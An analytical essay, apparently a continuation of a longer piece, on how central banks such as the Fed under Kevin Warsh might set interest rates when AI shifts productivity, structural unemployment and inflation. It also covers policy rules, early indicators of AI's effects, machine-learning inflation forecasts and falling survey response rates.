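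The difference rule still cuts interest rates too much while structural unemployment is rising. Suppose AI raises u* by 0.1 points a quarter for a year, unemployment rises with it, and inflation stays on target. There is no slack, yet the rule implies cuts totalling 2.4 points, compared with 0.4 points under a Taylor rule with an outdated u*. Once unemployment levels off, the difference rule implies no further cuts, but the policy rate stays at its lower level. If the earlier cuts push inflation up to 3 percent, the rule takes about seven quarters to reverse them, or less if unemployment falls. The rule also responds the same way to displacement and an ordinary slump when both produce the same unemployment and inflation.

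The difference rule's performance depends on how people form expectations. In a model where expected inflation follows past inflation, the rule had a loss of 5.13, compared with 2.53 for a rule designed for perfect knowledge but used with typical errors. It did better only when errors were three times as large. Other research is more favourable. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) found that a rule of this type chosen for one model worked nearly as well as possible in three others. *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge* (Orphanides and Williams, 2005) found that difference rules also did well when the public was still learning how the economy worked.

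Yellen worried mainly about overshooting. When she joined the Fed in 1994, the committee was raising rates at each meeting until it saw the economy slow, even though rate increases take a long time to work. The difference rule works the same way, and she calculated that it would have taken the policy rate into double digits by 1996. She conceded that the calculation was a little unfair, because the economy would have responded as rates rose.

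A similar calculation for 2026 gives an equally extreme result. American unemployment fell by half a percentage point over the year to November. If inflation averaged 3.5 percent, the rule would have raised the policy rate by about five percentage points, three of them because unemployment fell. But unemployment fell only because the labour force shrank, so much of that increase would have been a response to a change in labour supply.

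A central bank can use estimates of slack without relying on them heavily. Orphanides and Williams tested a mixed rule that put less than a quarter of the Taylor rule's weight on estimated slack. They found that its loss rose only from 1.40 with typical errors to 1.71 with errors three times as large. Yellen thought Fed officials should include the difference rule among the calculations they consult, which seems a better use for it than setting rates directly.

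### Waiting for clearer data

Musalem wants the Fed to use interest rates to restrain inflation until the data clearly show that higher productivity growth is bringing it down. He compares AI to a "news shock", in which people spend more now because they expect the economy to produce more later. If the productivity gains arrive, the Fed can cut rates then. If it tolerates inflation in the meantime and the gains never come, people may stop believing in the 2 percent target. Investors would then demand higher long-term interest rates, which would discourage the investment that low rates were supposed to encourage.

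Aldasoro and colleagues favour a gradual approach guided by the data, because a central bank could err in either direction. Strong activity might come from a temporary investment boom or from a lasting rise in capacity. Research on robust rules supports only part of this advice. As uncertainty about u* grows, the best rules respond less to estimated slack but more to changes in unemployment. A bank that responded slowly to both would be too cautious by that standard.

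If productivity has accelerated, waiting may do little harm at first. Suppose trend growth and r* both rise by 1.5 points, but the central bank notices neither and follows the Taylor rule. Output grows in line with its true potential, so the bank sees a false output gap that widens by 1.5 percent a year, and it raises its policy rate by 0.75 points a year in response. Its estimate of r* is also 1.5 points too low. The table shows how far the policy rate is from the correct one, in percentage points.

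| Time since the shift | Error from potential output | Error from r* | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 year | +0.75 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 years | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 15 quarters | +2.8 | −1.5 | +1.3 |

The best statistical method would need roughly fifteen quarters to detect a shift of this size. For the first two years, the bank's rate is too low, contrary to the usual fear that waiting keeps rates needlessly high. The errors cancel after two years whatever the size of the shift, provided that r* rises by the same amount.

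If r* doesn't rise, the policy rate is too high from the start, and 2.8 points too high by the fifteenth quarter. The gains might not raise r* if most of them went to people who save them. Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson, however, said that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates over time, even if inflation declined (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

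High rates might also slow the investment that expands capacity. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* makes this argument in defence of Warsh, warning of fewer new facilities, less hiring and slower housing construction. In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, however, a more aggressive response to inflation hardly slowed AI adoption, though it did reduce hours worked.

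Waiting does much more harm if AI destroys jobs and leaves too little spending. Each percentage point of slack in the American labour force means about 1.7 million people out of work. Changing rates gradually would add to the delay. If a central bank had set its rate two percentage points too high, cutting by a quarter point at every meeting would take a year to correct it.

### Warsh's early judgement

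Before he became Fed chair, Kevin Warsh argued that AI could lower inflation substantially (Schmedders, 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). The best argument for cutting rates on such a judgement, without confirmation, is that proof may take years and that Greenspan's similar judgement in 1996 turned out well.

In office, Warsh has been more cautious. At his first meeting as chair, in June 2026, the Fed held rates, and he announced task forces on five subjects, including productivity and jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). In July he told Congress that AI was likely to be a more significant shock than earlier technologies and that he wanted outsiders to contribute to the task force's work, FedScoop reported.

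In his August speech at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) said the Fed's "predominant focus right now should be on prices". Inflation on the Fed's preferred index was 3.7 percent over twelve months and 4.1 percent over six, while the labour market was consistent with full employment. The task forces' recommendations would come later and have no bearing on current decisions.

In October Warsh linked the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure (Almazora, 2026, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*). He also called AI a "shock" whose path might be "very bumpy", and pledged to contain inflation (ABC News, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*). Policymakers were by then considering "another" rate increase (Brown, 2026, *Warsh signals steady Fed outlook despite inflation jump*), which implies that they had already raised rates since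 July. In November many of his colleagues signalled support for further increases.

The Fed under Warsh has therefore followed something close to Musalem's strategy. Warsh may still believe that AI will eventually lower inflation, but by late 2026 he had not set policy as if it already had. *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026), an opinion column, argues that Warsh is betting on the long run while AI is adding to inflation now.

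The evidence for an early cut is also weaker than it was in 1996. Greenspan suspected hidden productivity growth because prices were rising more slowly than measured labour costs. In 2026 prices are rising faster than labour costs. Consumer prices rose by about 3.7 percent over the year, while labour costs per unit of output, estimated as pay growth minus productivity growth, rose by only about 1 percent. Energy, import prices and tariffs may explain some of the difference, but Warsh noted that profits at large listed companies had grown by more than 20 percent in a year and that margins were high. If AI is reducing costs, firms seem to be keeping most of the savings.

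Prices were also rising for goods and services that the AI boom had not made scarce. Smartphone prices rose at a record pace in October, but Warsh had already reported in August that prices were rising by more than 3 percent for 54 percent of the goods and services in the index. The usual share in the two decades before the pandemic was 32 percent. A central bank could reasonably ignore price increases caused by a temporary shortage of memory chips, but increases this widespread are harder to ignore.

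The productivity and jobs task force held a conference on 16 November, organised by the Federal Reserve Board and the San Francisco Fed (San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026)). Brown's *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (2026) reports that technology executives described large productivity gains. Such accounts can point to changes that official statistics miss, but surveys have found that executives report larger gains than their own firms' figures show.

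Warsh set out three scenarios at the conference. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes them as illustrations, not forecasts. In the best one, the benefits spread widely and the economy stays close to full employment. In another, growth is strong but automation raises unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows.

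In the second scenario, the extra unemployment counts as slack because it is above u*, the unemployment rate at full employment. But Barr warned that AI could raise u* itself, and lower interest rates could not reverse that increase. Rugaber reports that Fed staff have begun to evaluate scenarios for AI's impact. To be useful for policy, that work would need to identify evidence that would distinguish slack from a higher u*.

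Warsh has also refused to commit to a formula for how he would respond to new data, because he thinks economists do not understand the economy well enough. This leaves him free to react to something unprecedented. But outsiders cannot tell how much evidence he would need before cutting rates, so they could not easily distinguish a considered judgement from wishful thinking.

### Indicators for AI

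*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Fed staff, collects public indicators that could show AI's effects earlier. It arranges them in the order in which new technologies have usually changed the economy. AI first becomes more capable and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and finally productivity and employment change.

| Stage | Examples | What could give early warning | Why the cause may remain unclear |
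|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and costs | Length of software tasks AI can complete, cost of chips | AI becomes able to do more kinds of work | Firms may not find it worth using |
| Investment and adoption | Data-centre construction, share of firms using AI | Firms prepare to change how they work | Spending includes other equipment, and use may be shallow |
| Productivity and labour | Productivity by exposure to AI, youth unemployment, layoffs and vacancies | Changes concentrated where AI is used most | Exposed industries may already have had different trends |

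The first two stages are the most useful for detection because they could change before GDP or unemployment does. Break tests need data from after the break, whereas a sharp rise in adoption could give a central bank reason to expect one. Officials would see such a rise quickly because the Census Bureau's business survey provides adoption figures every two weeks. But the survey doesn't measure how intensively firms use AI, so a firm that drafts a few emails with it counts as much as one that has automated half its work.

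Attribution depends more on the third stage. Soto and colleagues say that a wider productivity gap between high- and low-exposure industries, or a sustained change in the employment of exposed groups, might signal a broader shift. In July 2026 they saw an economy that was still building AI capacity and no broad displacement of workers. Separate figures for layoffs and vacancies could show whether firms were cutting staff or just not hiring. But young workers in exposed industries also fared worse in earlier recessions, so officials would need to compare any new gap with the gaps in those recessions.

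The staff also estimated how much AI-related investment had added to GDP growth, after allowing for imported equipment. Such an estimate could help a central bank avoid mistaking a construction boom for higher productivity. It is rough because the national accounts have no separate category for AI, and it varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

The note sets no thresholds for its indicators. Officials who watch a dozen series without deciding beforehand what would count as unusual will probably find one that looks alarming. Past data could help set thresholds for layoffs or productivity gaps, but not for the AI measures, which have existed for only a few years.

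Companies' statements may reveal plans before they affect employment. Aldasoro and colleagues used a large language model to analyse companies' earnings calls and found that nearly 80 percent indicated plans to automate more of their production and replace more labour. This is a useful warning, but companies have reasons to impress investors, and layoffs remain low so far.

### Can machine learning recognise a new regime?

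Warsh expects AI to "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy" by improving forecasts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is* (2026). He complained that economists "torture data with old-fashioned models" to find the underlying trend in inflation.

Economists at the European Central Bank have developed a machine-learning model of inflation risk called a quantile regression forest. It combines many decision trees, each of which groups past periods by conditions such as energy prices and wage growth. To make a forecast, the model finds past periods that the trees often group with the present one. It then uses the range of inflation rates that followed those periods to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that inflation will exceed 3 percent, instead of predicting a single number.

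This can improve detection when inflation responds differently in different conditions. For example, a rise in energy prices may have more effect when inflation is already high, and the trees can capture this even if no economist specified it in advance. A change in the estimated risks could therefore be a sign of trouble before the central forecast moved.

The method works poorly when the present has no close precedent. A standard forest of this kind can only reuse inflation rates in its training data, so it assigns zero probability to any rate outside their range. Unfamiliar combinations of economic conditions are a more likely problem. If AI displaced workers while output grew strongly, the trees might match the present with past recessions because unemployment was rising, or with past booms because output was rising, and neither would be a reliable guide.

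Such a model's errors can still reveal a new regime. If its forecasts were accurate for years and then missed repeatedly in the same direction, economists would have good reason to suspect a break. The forecasts of the Fed's conventional model failed in this way in 1996 and 1997. But economists would still have to find the cause, and retraining the model on the new data could remove the errors without explaining them.

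Even a perfect inflation forecast could not distinguish a slump from AI displacing workers if both led to the same inflation. Machine learning would do more to help central banks tell the two apart if they used it to analyse data on individual workers and firms, where the two cases should look different.

### Falling response rates

All of these tools need good data, but statistical agencies are struggling to get people to answer surveys. The response rate for the household survey behind the American unemployment rate fell from about 90 percent in the early 2010s to below 70 percent by 2025. Only about a third of businesses now respond to the survey that supplies the vacancy data for the Beveridge curve.

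Fewer survey responses make estimates noisier. If the number of households contacted stays the same, a fall in the response rate from 90 to 70 percent raises the sampling error by about 13 percent. The time needed to detect a small shift grows roughly with the square of the noise, so if sampling error were the only noise, detection would take over a quarter longer.

A larger danger is that people who do not respond differ from those who do. Suppose 70 percent of the labour force responds and has an unemployment rate of 4 percent, while the rate among the other 30 percent is 6 percent. If AI then raises unemployment among the non-respondents to 8 percent, the true overall rate rises from 4.6 to 5.2 percent, but the survey still shows 4 percent. Statisticians reduce this bias by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, such as young men, but they cannot remove it if people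 who have lost their jobs are less likely to respond than others in the same group.

The Bank of England has had to judge the labour market without its usual measure of unemployment. In October 2023, Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended the main figures from its labour force survey after the response rate had fallen below 20 percent. For a time, it estimated changes in employment and unemployment from tax and benefit records instead.

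One of Warsh's five task forces is reviewing the Fed's use of existing data sources. Administrative records are the most promising supplement because they don't depend on people answering a survey. Warsh considers unemployment insurance claims, which are reported weekly, a reliable indicator. In August they were near their lowest level in decades. But claims largely miss graduates who have never had a job. Payroll tax records would show whether employers were hiring fewer of these graduates, but not whether those without jobs were studying, looking for work or no longer looking.
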